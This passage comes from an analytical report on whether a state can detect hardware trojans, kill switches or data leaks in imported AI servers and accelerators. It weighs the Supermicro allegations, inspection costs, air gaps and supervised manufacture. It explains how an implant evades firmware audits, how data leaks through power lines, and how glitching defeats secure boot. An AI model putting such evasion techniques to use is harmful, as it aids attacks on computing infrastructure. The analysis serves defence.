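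Supermicro also commissioned an audit, and announced in December 2018 that the outside firm had found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware" (Supermicro, 2018). *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) identifies the firm as Nardello & Co. The firm tested current boards and versions sold to Apple and Amazon, and examined software and design files.

The audit makes widespread tampering less likely, but Supermicro paid for it and did not announce how many boards the firm had tested. If the attackers had altered only a few boards, a sample could easily have missed them. The sample included the type of board pictured in Bloomberg's article, but that may not be the type the attackers were said to have altered. *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, identified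 the board in Bloomberg's animation as a Supermicro B1DRi and warned that the animation might be only an artist's concept.

### Bloomberg's 2021 report

Bloomberg published a second investigation on February 12, 2021, based on interviews with more than 50 people. Pixel Envy (2021), a technology blog, quotes its three main claims:

- In 2010, the US Defense Department found thousands of servers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that start the machine.
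- In 2014, Intel found that Chinese hackers had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site. The supplier was Supermicro.
- In 2015, the FBI warned several companies that Chinese agents had hidden an extra chip in one manufacturer's servers.

Only the third claim concerns an added chip. The first two concern software and firmware, which an inspector would check in other ways.

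Some sources now gave their names, but they described what others had told them. Mike Janke, a venture capitalist, said two security companies he advised had examined altered boards and confirmed the extra chips. Darren Mott, a retired FBI official, had heard about an added component from a colleague in October 2018. Pixel Envy notes that Bloomberg's first article appeared that month, so the colleague may have been describing it. Mike Quinn, a cybersecurity executive, recalled a briefing by Air Force officials who said the attackers had designed the chip into the board so that it would pass quality tests.

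Supermicro again denied the allegations. It quoted the NSA as saying it "cannot confirm" that the incident or the response to it ever occurred (Supermicro, 2021). The company also said that an Intel employee had once raised a question it could not verify, and that it had taken precautions anyway.

The 2021 report also gave a different account of where the alleged tampering happened. Bloomberg's sources had blamed subcontractors' factories in 2018, but in 2021 six former officials said that workers associated with Supermicro had customized the sections that held part of the malicious start-up code. Investigators had found the same code in servers from different factories, which suggested that someone had added it during design. If so, Supermicro would be an untrusted designer, and comparing its servers with its own files would not reveal the code.

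### Secrecy and the missing chip

Bloomberg's best argument is that it had many sources, from several agencies and companies. None of them produced a chip, but secrecy could explain that, since any altered boards that investigators seized might still be classified. DCD reports Bloomberg's claim that officials often left suspect servers in place so that China would not learn of the investigation. The 2021 report also described small batches of altered boards, so most Supermicro customers would never have had one. Company executives could have sincerely denied the reports without knowing what a few employees had told the FBI.

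The second report persuaded the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had rejected the 2018 story partly because he expected someone to publish a photograph of the chip. He wrote in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* in 2021, "I seem to have been wrong". He added in the comments that he knew independently that the Defense Department took the threat seriously and was funding research on defenses. His comment is good evidence that officials think such attacks are possible, but weak evidence that this one happened.

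Critics reply that Supermicro's boards were widely available and that many people had a strong incentive to find an implant. Ten companies and a utility told Bloomberg that officials had warned them about Supermicro, but none reported finding anything. Intel, the Pentagon and NASA kept buying from the company. No other news organization had independently confirmed the story by the time of the second report. *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021) quotes the security researcher Matt Tait, who thought the claims were too serious to rest on "third- and fourth-hand sourcing".

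Tait suspected that briefings about infected Supermicro firmware in 2016 had turned into a story about tiny chips as people retold them. DCD's article shows how this can happen. It attributes the Defense Department incident to "secret chips" on the motherboards, although Bloomberg had described malicious code in the chips that start a server.

The number of sources matters less if they depend on each other. Suppose one witness's account triples the odds that the story is true. Seventeen independent witnesses would multiply the odds by 3¹⁷, about 129 million. If all 17 had heard it from the same briefing, the odds would only triple. Bloomberg's sources were probably between these two cases, but outsiders can't tell where.

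As of December 2026, nobody is known to have publicly produced an altered board, a photograph of a chip or a laboratory report. Several people have described on the record how US officials warned companies about Supermicro, so the evidence for those warnings is fairly good. The evidence that the chips existed is weak, and has become weaker each year that nobody produces one.

### Hudson's implant

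Supermicro argued that an added chip would be "virtually impossible" to make work, because an outsider would not know the board's full design. Hudson showed that this was wrong by building one. The BMC loads its firmware from a flash memory chip each time it starts, and the data pass through a small resistor on the way. His implant takes the place of that resistor. It works in four steps:

1. It draws power from the data signal, so it needs no power connection of its own.
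2. It works out the speed of the signal from the pattern of ones and zeros.
3. It waits for an empty part of the area where the BMC stores its settings.
4. It replaces the empty data with a file containing commands, which the BMC then carries out.

The implant can change a one into a zero, but not the reverse. If the memory sends a bit *d* and the implant applies a bit *m*, the BMC receives

*r* = *d* AND *m*.

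Empty flash memory contains only ones, so *r* = *m* and the implant can write any message. Where the memory holds data, about half the bits are zeros. The implant fails wherever the message requires a one and the memory sends a zero, which happens for about a quarter of the bits in a random message. The chance of writing a random 64-bit message over ordinary data is therefore (3/4)⁶⁴, or about 1 in 100 million.

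Hudson's prototype was larger than the resistor and only made the BMC print a message. It worked about once in 80 attempts, while a simulated version worked about half the time. He regards reliability and size as ordinary engineering problems. A complete small processor would fit easily inside the resistor's package. He also found a simpler attack on another manufacturer's board, where two-way access to the BMC's maintenance port gave full control without a password.

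This implant would defeat some of the checks in a firmware audit. An inspector who read the flash memory would find the original firmware, because the implant alters the data only after it leaves the memory. To see the altered data, the inspector would have to measure the signal at the BMC's pins, which are underneath the chip. Monitoring the BMC's network port might also reveal nothing suspicious, because the BMC could pass stolen data to the main processor, which would send it with normal traffic. However, an X-ray would show a chip where there should be a resistor.

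Hudson's work shows that an implant like Bloomberg's is plausible. He does not know whether the attack happened, and he agrees with Supermicro that it would be hard to carry out in a factory. The factory usually doesn't know which customer will get a board, so altered boards could reach people who might discover the implant. A part buried between the board's layers would also be hard to explain as an accident.

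### Interception in transit

An attacker can avoid these problems by altering equipment after it leaves the factory. According to documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, the agency intercepted shipments of equipment such as Cisco network switches, installed implants, and resealed the packages before sending them on to customers.

An NSA catalog cited by Hudson lists products for this purpose. FIREWALK is a small computer inside a network socket, and GODSURGE is an implant for Dell servers that gives access to the main processor through its test port. The catalog also includes malicious firmware, which an X-ray would not reveal because it adds no parts.

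Interception affects only the intended target and leaves the manufacturer's records and other customers' boards clean, so the manufacturer can honestly deny tampering. This should concern a state that imports AI servers, especially since US authorities have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments. Servers bought through smugglers may be even riskier, because they pass through more hands and the buyer cannot easily ask the manufacturer to confirm their history. Prosecutors in Taiwan say this trade includes Supermicro servers. *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a court there detained two of the company's employees in an investigation into the alleged smuggling of Nvidia-equipped servers to China.

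Comparing boards works best for detecting tampering with a single shipment. A state could compare its boards with boards of the same model bought anonymously in another country, and it could have its own staff accompany a few servers from the factory.

### What a clean board inspection shows

If an inspector photographs and X-rays a board and finds every part in its expected place, it is unlikely that someone has added a separate chip. This does not rule out changes to the circuits inside the GPU, a counterfeit chip with a similar structure, malicious firmware, or a malicious part that the board's designer included from the start. An AI server also contains several boards, including network cards and the board that carries the GPUs, and a clean motherboard is no evidence that the others are clean. Because X-rays leave the boards usable, a state can install the same boards it inspects.

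### What a credible finding would need

Unproven allegations can do lasting harm. Supermicro's share price fell sharply after the 2018 report before recovering, and the company moved manufacturing out of China because its customers were worried. Although the 2021 report did not accuse the company's executives of taking part, a 2026 French article, *Un cadre supérieur de Nvidia impliqué dans un réseau de contrebande*, still describes Supermicro as a company suspected of spying on its American customers. A government that makes such an accusation without evidence, as China did with the H20, may also make its next warning less credible.

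A state that really found an implant could make a much stronger case by publishing or sharing the following:

- The altered board, with a record of everyone who had handled it since it left the factory. Without this record, the seller could say that the state had added the part itself.
- A normal board of the same model and revision, ideally with the manufacturer's drawings, to show that the part does not belong there.
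- X-ray and microscope images of the inside of the part.
- Recordings of the signals on both sides of the part, showing what it changes and what triggers it.
- Results from an independent laboratory that has examined the same board, and enough detail for other owners to check theirs.

The ProASIC3 dispute suggests how much such details help, because people there went from arguing about whether the access existed to arguing about what it was for. Even with all of this, the state might not know who added the part. It could start by tracing the route of every altered board. If the boards came from several factories but passed through the same warehouse, interception would be the most likely explanation.

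## Sampling, time and cost

X-raying a circuit board leaves it usable, but imaging a chip layer by layer destroys the chip. A state that checks imported accelerators this way has to decide how many to destroy and how closely to examine each one. No published search for trojans is known to have covered a whole chip as large as an H100, so any estimate of time and cost has to be scaled up from results on much smaller areas.

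### How many chips to destroy

Suppose that someone has altered a fraction *f* of the chips in a large shipment, and that an inspection catches an altered chip with probability *d*. If the state inspects *n* chips chosen at random, its chance of finding at least one altered chip is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/(*fd*) when *fd* is small.

| Share of chips altered | Chips needed if *d* = 1 | Chips needed if *d* = 0.5 | Value of chips destroyed if *d* = 1 |
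|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 5 | $30,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | $870,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | $90 million |

The last column assumes a round price of $30,000 per accelerator for illustration. Actual prices depend on the model, date and order size, so a state can use the price on its own invoice instead. At $30,000, a shipment of 10,000 chips costs $300 million, and destroying 299 of them wastes 3% of that.

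The formula assumes that the shipment is much larger than the sample. If ten chips out of 10,000 are altered, the state needs to inspect about 2,590 chips, somewhat fewer than the table suggests. If only one is altered, the state has to destroy 9,500 chips to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The smallest *f* the state should plan for depends on the harm it fears. A kill switch in 0.1% of the chips would disable ten accelerators in a data center of 10,000, and the owner could replace them. A state worried mainly about a mass shutdown might be satisfied with detecting alterations in 10% of its chips, which takes a sample of 29. Sampling is less effective against exfiltration, because a single altered chip in the right machine might leak something valuable.

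The formula also treats each inspection as an independent chance to catch the trojan. This is reasonable if misses come from dust or a bad image. But if the trojan consists of cells that look identical to the ones they replaced, the same method will miss it every time, so *d* is zero and destroying more chips doesn't help.

A state could save money by examining accelerators that have already broken down. They would not be a random sample, though, and the seller may want them back under warranty.

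### Altered masks and altered shipments

If an attacker altered the mask for a die as large as the H100's, every chip printed from it would have the same trojan, and one good inspection could reveal it. The largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once is 33 by 26 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters (Chip Scale Review, 2024). The H100's die takes up 95% of that, so each exposure prints only one. A mask for a smaller chip holds several copies of the design, and an attacker could alter just one of them.

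The same is true of a kill switch that the designer put in the layout, provided the state can recognize it. A designer could also include the circuit in every die and enable it in only some, for instance by burning fuses after manufacture. The state could then find the circuit by examining any of the chips, but could not tell from that chip which customers had an active one.

Dubrova and colleagues point out that changes made in manufacture may affect only selected chips. To alter only some H100s, a foundry would need a second mask for at least one layer and separate wafers to print with it. Someone would then have to track the altered dies through packaging and distribution to the right customer. If every chip sent to one country were altered, the state would need only a few of them to compare with chips bought abroad. Sampling is least effective when an attacker mixes a few altered chips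 into a large order.

### Scaling up a published scan

Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to image 0.962 square millimeters of a 28 nm chip. At that rate, one layer of an H100's 814-square-millimeter die would take

(814 / 0.962) × 36 ≈ 30,500 hours,

or 3.5 years on one microscope. A hundred microscopes could do it in about 13 days.

This illustration assumes that the microscopes run day and night and that every image is usable. It also assumes that the settings for a 28 nm chip would be good enough for an H100, which is probably wrong because the H100's features are much smaller. The number of pixels in an image of area *A* is

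*N* = *A* / *s*²,

where *s* is the width of a pixel. Halving the width quadruples the number of pixels, and the time grows in proportion if the microscope spends equally long on each. With pixels half as wide, the scan of one layer would take 14 years on one microscope. With pixels a quarter as wide, it would take 56.

Reducing noise also takes time. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of electrons that hit each pixel, so doubling the ratio at the same beam current takes four times as long. Some layers also need more detail than others. Dubrova and colleagues cite an estimate that a high-quality image of the contact layer, which an inspector needs to detect changes in doping, costs 16 times as much as an image of a metal layer. Pixels a quarter as wide would account for that factor.

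Checking the wiring as well as the cells requires imaging every layer. Baker and colleagues quote up to 100 layers for a modern chip. An inspector could take fewer images than there are layers, since one image can show a layer of wires together with the vias that meet it. If an H100 needed 30 images of its full area, imaging would take 104 years on one microscope, or just over a year on a hundred. The upper layers would take less time because their thicker wires can be imaged with larger pixels.

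### Reviewing the false alarms

Puschner and colleagues' software wrongly flagged 360 of the 1.47 million cells on the 28 nm chip. At the same rate, an H100 with 20 billion gates, each counted as one cell, would produce about 4.9 million false alarms. A person who reviewed 500 images a day would need about 39 working years to check them all.

The false-alarm rate could well be lower in practice. On the 65 nm chip, the same software wrongly flagged only six of 571,060 cells. At that rate, an H100 would produce about 210,000 false alarms. The rate could also be higher, because smaller cells are harder to tell apart.

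An inspector looking for a trojan in the masks can remove most false alarms by imaging a second chip. Dust rarely lands on the same cell twice, but a trojan in the masks appears in the same place on every chip. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of 0.0245%, the share of cells flagged on both chips is

0.000245² ≈ 0.00000006,

or about 1,200 cells in an H100. One person could review those in a few days. The real number would be higher, since some kinds of cell may confuse the software on every chip.

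This shortcut fails if only a few chips are altered, because the trojan would probably be on just one of the two chips, and the comparison would discard it as it discards dust. The inspector would then have to follow up every alarm on every chip. For a sample of 299 H100s, that means about 1.5 billion alarms, far too many for people to review. Software could send the microscope back for a sharper image of each flagged cell, but nobody has published a test of this on anything like that scale.

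### Microscopes with many beams

A multi-beam microscope scans with dozens of electron beams at once instead of one, each with its own detector. The German company ZEISS sells one with 91 beams, the MultiSEM 706, and advertises it for finding built-in backdoors, among other uses. According to ZEISS's *Speed revolution*, it images a square centimeter in about three hours with pixels 3.5 nanometers wide. An older model took about six hours, according to another version of ZEISS's page.

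At three hours per square centimeter, imaging one layer of an H100 would take about 24 hours and produce about 73 terabytes of images. This is about 1,250 times as fast as the scan of the 28 nm chip. The extra beams can explain a factor of 91. The rest must come from other differences, such as pixel size, time per pixel and time lost moving the sample.

ZEISS has also built a larger version. *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nickell and Zeidler, 2019) describes using it to image a graphics processor that had already been taken apart. The instrument recorded 1.7 billion pixels in 0.6 seconds, with each pixel 5 nanometers wide. Covering one layer of an H100 would take about 19,000 such images, or a little over three hours of scanning, not counting the time needed to move the chip between images.

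| Method | One layer of an H100 | Thirty layers |
|---|---|---|
| One microscope at the speed of the 28 nm scan | 3.5 years | 104 years |
| A hundred such microscopes | 13 days | 1 year |
| One 91-beam microscope, 3.5 nm pixels | 1 day | 1 month |
| One 91-beam microscope, 1.75 nm pixels | 4 days | 4 months |
| One 331-beam microscope, 5 nm pixels, scanning only | 3 hours | 4 days |

The multi-beam figures come from the manufacturer and cover only imaging, but they contradict the conclusion that a whole accelerator is too large to image. A well-equipped state could image an entire H100 in months if it could remove each layer cleanly and if pixels of this size showed enough detail.

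### What RAVEN achieved

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, tried to combine these steps in a program called Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics (RAVEN). It aimed to build a system that could image and reconstruct every layer of one square centimeter of a 10 nm chip within 25 days. At that speed, an area the size of an H100's die would take about 200 days. Thirty scans of a square centimeter on ZEISS's 91-beam microscope would take less than four days, leaving most of the 25 for delayering, repeated scans and reconstruction.

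One team used a ZEISS multi-beam microscope and built a new machine for removing layers. DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025), in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, describe how it works:

1. Grind the silicon on the back of the chip to less than 5 micrometers.
2. Examine the doped regions with an electron microscope, which helps to identify the types of transistor.
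3. Remove the remaining silicon with a gas, xenon difluoride. This also etches away the transistors' fins but leaves the insulation between them.
4. Sweep a beam of argon ions across the chip to wear away one layer at a time. Water vapor on the surface evens out the rates at which metal and insulation disappear.
5. Watch the ultraviolet light that the surface gives off. Each material emits at different wavelengths, so the light shows when the beam has reached the next layer.

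The team delayered 10 nm chips across their full area, and its images were sharp enough to distinguish individual vias. But the microscope was near the limit of its resolution, and an H100 has smaller features. Some areas also wore away more slowly than others. For example, capacitors on the chip collected electric charge, which left remnants of one layer covering the next. Uneven brightness along the wires made them difficult or impossible for conventional software to trace, although early attempts with AI were more promising.

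Stitching the images together is also a large job. Zhang, van der Wal and colleagues, in *Fast, Full Chip Image Stitching of Nanoscale Integrated Circuits*, estimate that one layer of a one-square-centimeter die produces a million single-beam images at a resolution of 4 nanometers. An H100 would produce about eight million per layer. Large overlaps between images make stitching easier but slow the scan. Rows of parallel wires look the same after a small sideways shift, so the software can line up the wrong ones. When it can't find a consistent fit, the microscope retakes the images.

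RAVEN therefore showed that the main steps can work on a fairly modern chip. Neither paper reports the time needed for a whole chip or presents a complete circuit recovered from one, so the 25-day figure remains a target. The intelligence agencies may have better unpublished results.

Newer chips are harder still. Engineers at Annapurna Labs, which designs chips for Amazon, worked with the microscope maker Thermo Fisher on a similar technique that uses a beam of xenon ions. Haimson, Dessolier and colleagues call the technique standard in the industry but say that chips beyond the 3 nm node pose "unprecedented challenges" for removing one layer at a time.

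### Dividing the work

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to divide the work. With 30 copies of a chip and 30 multi-beam microscopes, a laboratory could remove a different number of layers from each copy and image all 30 layers at once. The imaging would then take about a day instead of a month. The chips would cost $900,000 at $30,000 each, or $2.7 million if the laboratory used three copies per layer to reduce errors. The laboratory could also cut a chip into pieces and image them separately.

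Using a different copy of the chip for each layer works only if all the copies are the same, so it suits a search for a trojan in the masks or the design. If one of the 30 chips had an extra circuit, the laboratory would see only one layer of that chip, and the circuit might not show in that layer.

An inspector can save more time by imaging only the blocks that matter most for security, such as the processor that checks firmware signatures. If these took up 1% of an H100's die, imaging one layer of them would take 13 days at the speed of the 28 nm scan, or about 15 minutes with a 91-beam microscope.

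If the foundry is the suspect, inspectors have good reason to concentrate on these blocks, because its trojan has to connect to a wire that matters for security. According to *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, the attacker has little freedom to move existing circuits, because doing so could upset the chip's timing and delay production, which usually takes about three months. Even a trojan in a distant corner needs a wire to the circuit it attacks, and an inspector who images all the wiring around that circuit could find that wire.

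An attacker has more options with a kill switch, though, because a chip can fail in many ways. Interfering with its clock, power supply or instructions could stop it. An untrusted designer has even more options.

Scanning coarsely and then rescanning selected areas, as Al Hasan and colleagues propose, has a similar weakness. A scan with pixels four times as wide takes one-sixteenth of the time. Rescanning 5% of the chip at full resolution would bring the total to about 11% of the time for a full scan. This helps if the coarse images show which areas to rescan. They may show an added block of logic but are unlikely to reveal one swapped cell among billions.

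### The speed of X-ray imaging

X-ray imaging could make delayering unnecessary. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022; copy on StatNano, 2022) estimates that mapping the wiring of an advanced processor at a synchrotron takes more than a day and could soon take hours.

Published speeds make this hard to believe for a whole accelerator at full detail. Even if the instrument that set the 4-nanometer record could capture 20-nanometer elements at its usual 14,000 a second, in a day it would cover a cube only about 21 micrometers on each side. For that experiment, the researchers cut a sample less than 5 micrometers across out of a chip, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*.

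Laboratory X-ray machines are easier to access but slower, and their images are less sharp. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built one from an electron microscope and a fast X-ray detector. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) report in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* that it imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometers of a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours for their earlier detector. They calculate that less than two hours would have given similar quality. Even at two hours per scan, imaging a whole H100 to the same depth of 3.3 micrometers would take about 500 years. The resolution of 75 to 80 nanometers was also too coarse to show the finest wires in an H100.

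### What an inspection might cost

There is little public evidence on prices, so any estimate of the total cost depends on assumptions. Karadağ and colleagues describe the preparation and imaging equipment for this work as "multi-million-dollar". ZEISS does not list a price, and commercial laboratories usually quote for each job.

Suppose a state spends $10 million on a multi-beam microscope and delayering equipment and uses them for five years. It also employs ten specialists at $200,000 a year each, including overheads. The laboratory then costs $4 million a year. With chips at $30,000, the costs might be as follows:

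| Inspection | Assumed work | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Partial check | Cell layer of two to five chips, about one month | $400,000 to $1 million |
| Full layout comparison | Thirty layers of three chips, 3 to 12 months of imaging, plus review of alarms | $2 million to $15 million |
| Full reverse engineering | All of the above, plus 500 to 2,500 working years of analysis | $100 million to over $500 million |

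The estimate for a partial check is the best supported, because researchers have carried out such checks on smaller chips and the imaging time follows from ZEISS's published speed. The prices are still assumptions, as is the software's ability to handle an H100's cells. The check would cover only trojans that all the chips share and that visibly change the cell layer.

The range for a full layout comparison is partly based on evidence. RAVEN's published work supports the assumption that a laboratory can delayer and image a modern chip, but not that it could do so 30 times in a row without spoiling a layer. The comparison would also require the seller to provide the layout. Most of the upper figure is the cost of having people review false alarms, so better software could lower it considerably.

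The range for full reverse engineering is little more than a guess, because nobody has published an example on this scale. For comparison, Chip Scale Review puts the cost of designing an advanced chip from scratch at over half a billion dollars. Analysts would not have to invent the circuits, but they would have to work out what the designers meant without their notes. AI could reduce the cost of reverse engineering more than the other costs, since nearly all of it pays for people to read and interpret circuits.

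All three estimates cover only the compute die. An inspector would have to take the H100's memory stacks apart separately. The estimates also assume that the state is looking for something present in every chip. Checking the cell layer of 299 chips for a trojan that might be in only 1% of them would cost $9 million in chips and take one multi-beam microscope about ten months, not counting the time needed to review false alarms.

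## Isolation and supervised manufacture as substitutes for detection

A state that cannot prove that its AI chips are clean can still limit the harm a hidden function could do. It can isolate the chips or compare their results with those of other chips. For future purchases, it can try to have its own inspectors watch the chips being made. Isolation works much better against leaks than against a kill switch, because stolen data has to leave the building to be useful, while a chip can stop working without any outside contact.

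### Keeping data in

The simplest form of isolation is an air gap, meaning that the machines have no connection to any outside network. Staff still have to bring in data and take out results, either by carrying drives or by using a one-way link. This link is typically an optical fiber with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software can send data backward. An inbound link prevents leaks but could deliver a trigger, while an outbound link blocks remote commands but could let a trojan hide stolen data in the results.

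If a site needs traffic in both directions, it can monitor the connection and limit its speed. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar limit as a way to prevent large training runs. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links to each other, but the group's link to everything else would be too slow to carry much more than text answers.

Such a limit works against bulk theft. Suppose a trojan hides one bit in each of a million answers a day by choosing between two equally good words. Sending the 80 gigabytes in one H100's memory would take about 1,750 years, but a 256-bit encryption key could be sent in only 256 answers. The thief also has to see the answers, which is easy if the site serves the public.

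Chips can also leak data without a network. In 2018, researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed that malicious software on an air-gapped computer can send data through the power lines by varying the processor's workload. They received about 1,000 bits a second from the computer's power cable and 10 bits a second from the building's electrical panel. At the slower rate, sending a 256-bit key would take 26 seconds, and sending the contents of an H100's memory would take about 2,000 years. Other experiments have sent data through fan noise and radio emissions from memory.

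Metal shielding blocks most radio signals, and filters and guarded cables make power lines harder to exploit. It is unclear how well the power-line method would work in a large data center. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's report that training one of its Llama models made power use swing suddenly by tens of megawatts. These swings could drown out a trojan's signal but could also hide one sent by many infected chips together.

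*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) explains why it is hard for one state to prove to another that no signal leaves a data center. The inspector has to rule out every device that could transmit, including any brought in later, perhaps on a small drone. A state that only wants to protect its own data has an easier task because it controls the building and the staff. It should also destroy broken accelerators instead of returning them under warranty, since a trojan could have stored data in them.

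### Triggers that isolation does not block

Isolation is much less effective against a kill switch, and how much it helps depends on the trigger.

| Trigger | Does isolation block it? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| Command over a network | Yes, with a full air gap | Filtering commands on a monitored link |
| Radio signal | Only with shielding | Checking the package and board for antennas |
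| Running time or usage count | No | Switching chips off regularly |
| Calendar date | No | Giving the chip a false date |
| Value in ordinary data | No | Converting data to another format first |
| Missing license or signal | No, and isolation may activate it | Long trials of isolated chips |

The remedies in the last column are partial. Switching a chip off resets a counter that needs power to keep its value, but a designer could store the count permanently by burning fuses. An accelerator would normally get the date from its host, so the owner could set the host's clock back, though this may disrupt other software. A trigger value could arrive in a public dataset or a downloaded AI model. Converting the numbers to a different precision would change many of their bits, but a careful attacker could choose a value that survives common conversions.

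Isolation works especially badly against a kill switch that activates when an expected message fails to arrive, because cutting the connection sets it off. Isolation also does not remove the need for a license. Harack and colleagues point out that offline licenses work even in air-gapped facilities. According to Scher and Thiergart, staff could deliver each license on a physical drive, and the license could allow a fixed running time or number of calculations. The state could look for a hidden switch triggered by a missing message by running some chips in isolation for six months, but this test would miss a switch that waits seven months to activate.

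The owner does have the advantage of possessing the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an attack in which someone replaces a chip's firmware and then briefly disturbs its supply voltage as secure boot checks the signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the check can wrongly succeed. A state might be able to use this attack to restart accelerators that their firmware had disabled. Scher and Thiergart think firmware licenses on current chips are very unlikely to withstand a state's attempts to defeat them. This weakness, a problem for anyone enforcing an agreement, would help an owner facing a hostile seller.

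This would not help if the kill switch had damaged the silicon. *Technical Options* proposes scattering thousands or millions of antifuses through a chip as a defense against tampering. These tiny connections start open and close permanently under high voltage, and closing them would make the chip unusable. A saboteur could hide the same mechanism in an ordinary accelerator.

Keeping some accelerators switched off in reserve would protect against a kill switch that triggers after a set running time. Starting the others at different times would prevent them all from reaching the limit together. AI chips often break down, so a few failures would not be evidence of sabotage, but thousands within an hour would be much harder to explain as ordinary faults.

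### The costs of isolation

A public cloud service cannot use an air gap, because its customers have to reach it. Some cloud companies outside the United States must also run Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence as a condition of doing business, and the location check requires an outside connection.

An isolated site can still install updates from a drive, but staff have to check each one and carry it in. Delaying updates is less dangerous there, since outside attackers have more trouble reaching known flaws. Vendor support is a bigger problem, because the seller's engineers can't diagnose faults remotely and error logs sent to them could contain hidden data. The state can have its own staff review the logs before release, or pay for engineers to work on site under supervision.

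Isolation is therefore practical for military work and for training a model on stored data, but not for a public chatbot. A state could train a model in isolation and then run it on connected machines, but the model's weights would be exposed to any trojan in those machines.

### Comparing chips from different suppliers

A trojan could also introduce errors into a chip's results. An owner can detect this by running the same work on chips from different suppliers and comparing the answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors do this with their own equipment to detect backdoors that the suppliers have not coordinated. The comparison works even if both chips have trojans, provided they don't make the same error.

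Chips without trojans also disagree slightly, because they round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different accelerators add numbers in different orders, so the owner has to tolerate small differences, and a trojan could keep its errors within that tolerance. When a language model generates text, a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it.

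Running every task twice roughly doubles the cost, so an owner might repeat only a random sample. If a trojan corrupts one task in 10,000 and the owner repeats 1% of tasks, the owner would need to run about three million tasks to have a 95% chance of repeating a corrupted one.

Comparison does not prevent a shutdown. It would only show that a chip had stopped, which the owner would notice anyway. Buying from two suppliers limits the damage, because a kill switch in one supplier's chips would leave the other's running. But Nvidia's main American rival, AMD, is subject to the same government and also uses TSMC's factories, so the two are not fully independent. Comparison also makes leaks more likely, because the data now passes through a second supplier's chips.

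Comparing processors' outputs can make a shutdown easier to cause. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could falsify a result alone, but either could lock the device by making its processor give a wrong output. *Technical Options* suggests using three processors and deciding the output by vote, though it warns that using several suppliers may increase the risk of sabotage by one compromised processor.

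| Arrangement | Suppliers needed to falsify a result | Suppliers needed to stop the device |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 1 |
| Two that must agree | 2 | 1 |
| Three with a majority vote | 2 | 2 |

The table assumes that everyone can trust the circuit that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie would protect that circuit with a mutually trusted enclosure or several nested enclosures from different blocs.

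### Inspectors in the factory

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify advanced chips after manufacture without destroying them, and that the alternative is to build the chips cooperatively. Aarne and Petrie describe how inspectors could supervise production of a small security chip:

1. Lock the factory's machines to the approved design, so that any change needs an inspector's authorization.
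2. Keep cameras and at least one representative of each major bloc in the factory.
3. Send the chips to randomly chosen test sites, run by someone other than the manufacturer.
4. Ship them in packaging that shows signs of tampering.
5. Test a random sample thoroughly, perhaps one in 1,000, and image some of these chips in detail.
6. Give each customer a random selection of the finished devices.

The sample alone gives only modest protection. If 1,000 chips have been altered, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one, but if only 100 have, the chance is less than 10%. The inspectors might also fail to recognize an altered chip, so the other steps matter more.

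Random allocation could be especially useful to an importing state and costs little. If the state's representatives choose its accelerators at random from the seller's whole output, a saboteur can't direct altered chips to that state. To be sure of reaching it, the saboteur would have to alter a large share of all the chips, including those for the seller's domestic customers. This only works for a widely sold product, so it would not have helped with the H20, which Nvidia made for China.

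Researchers disagree about whether governments and companies would accept inspectors. Scher and Thiergart estimate that physical inspection and monitoring of chip factories could begin within a year, but they assume strong political commitment. Harack and colleagues expect intense opposition, because inspectors could learn trade secrets from companies such as TSMC and Nvidia. The second view seems more realistic for an ordinary purchase, because most importing states have little to offer in return for access and the American government may not want their inspectors in the factories.

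The factory's own staff make it harder for a foundry to alter a chip secretly. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, because changes need several approvals and leave a paper trail. This offers less protection against a designer who included the kill switch from the start, since the factory would have no change to approve.

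For that reason, the state would also need people at the design house. Scher and Thiergart suggest a small group of experts from each country, working under strict rules to protect confidential designs. Reviewers present during the design process can ask why each circuit is there instead of having to guess from the finished design.

Aarne and Petrie think some states will insist on a completely new, jointly developed design because finished designs can hide subtle weaknesses. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. In a joint project, all sides would have to accept the justification for each design choice. Such a process is feasible for a small security chip, but hardly for an accelerator with 80 billion transistors.

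### A small chip that both sides can inspect

It may be easier to leave the accelerator as it is and put a small, trusted chip next to it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes such a device, called a flexHEG. An open-source "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world, where it can read and encrypt the data passing in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure protects both chips.

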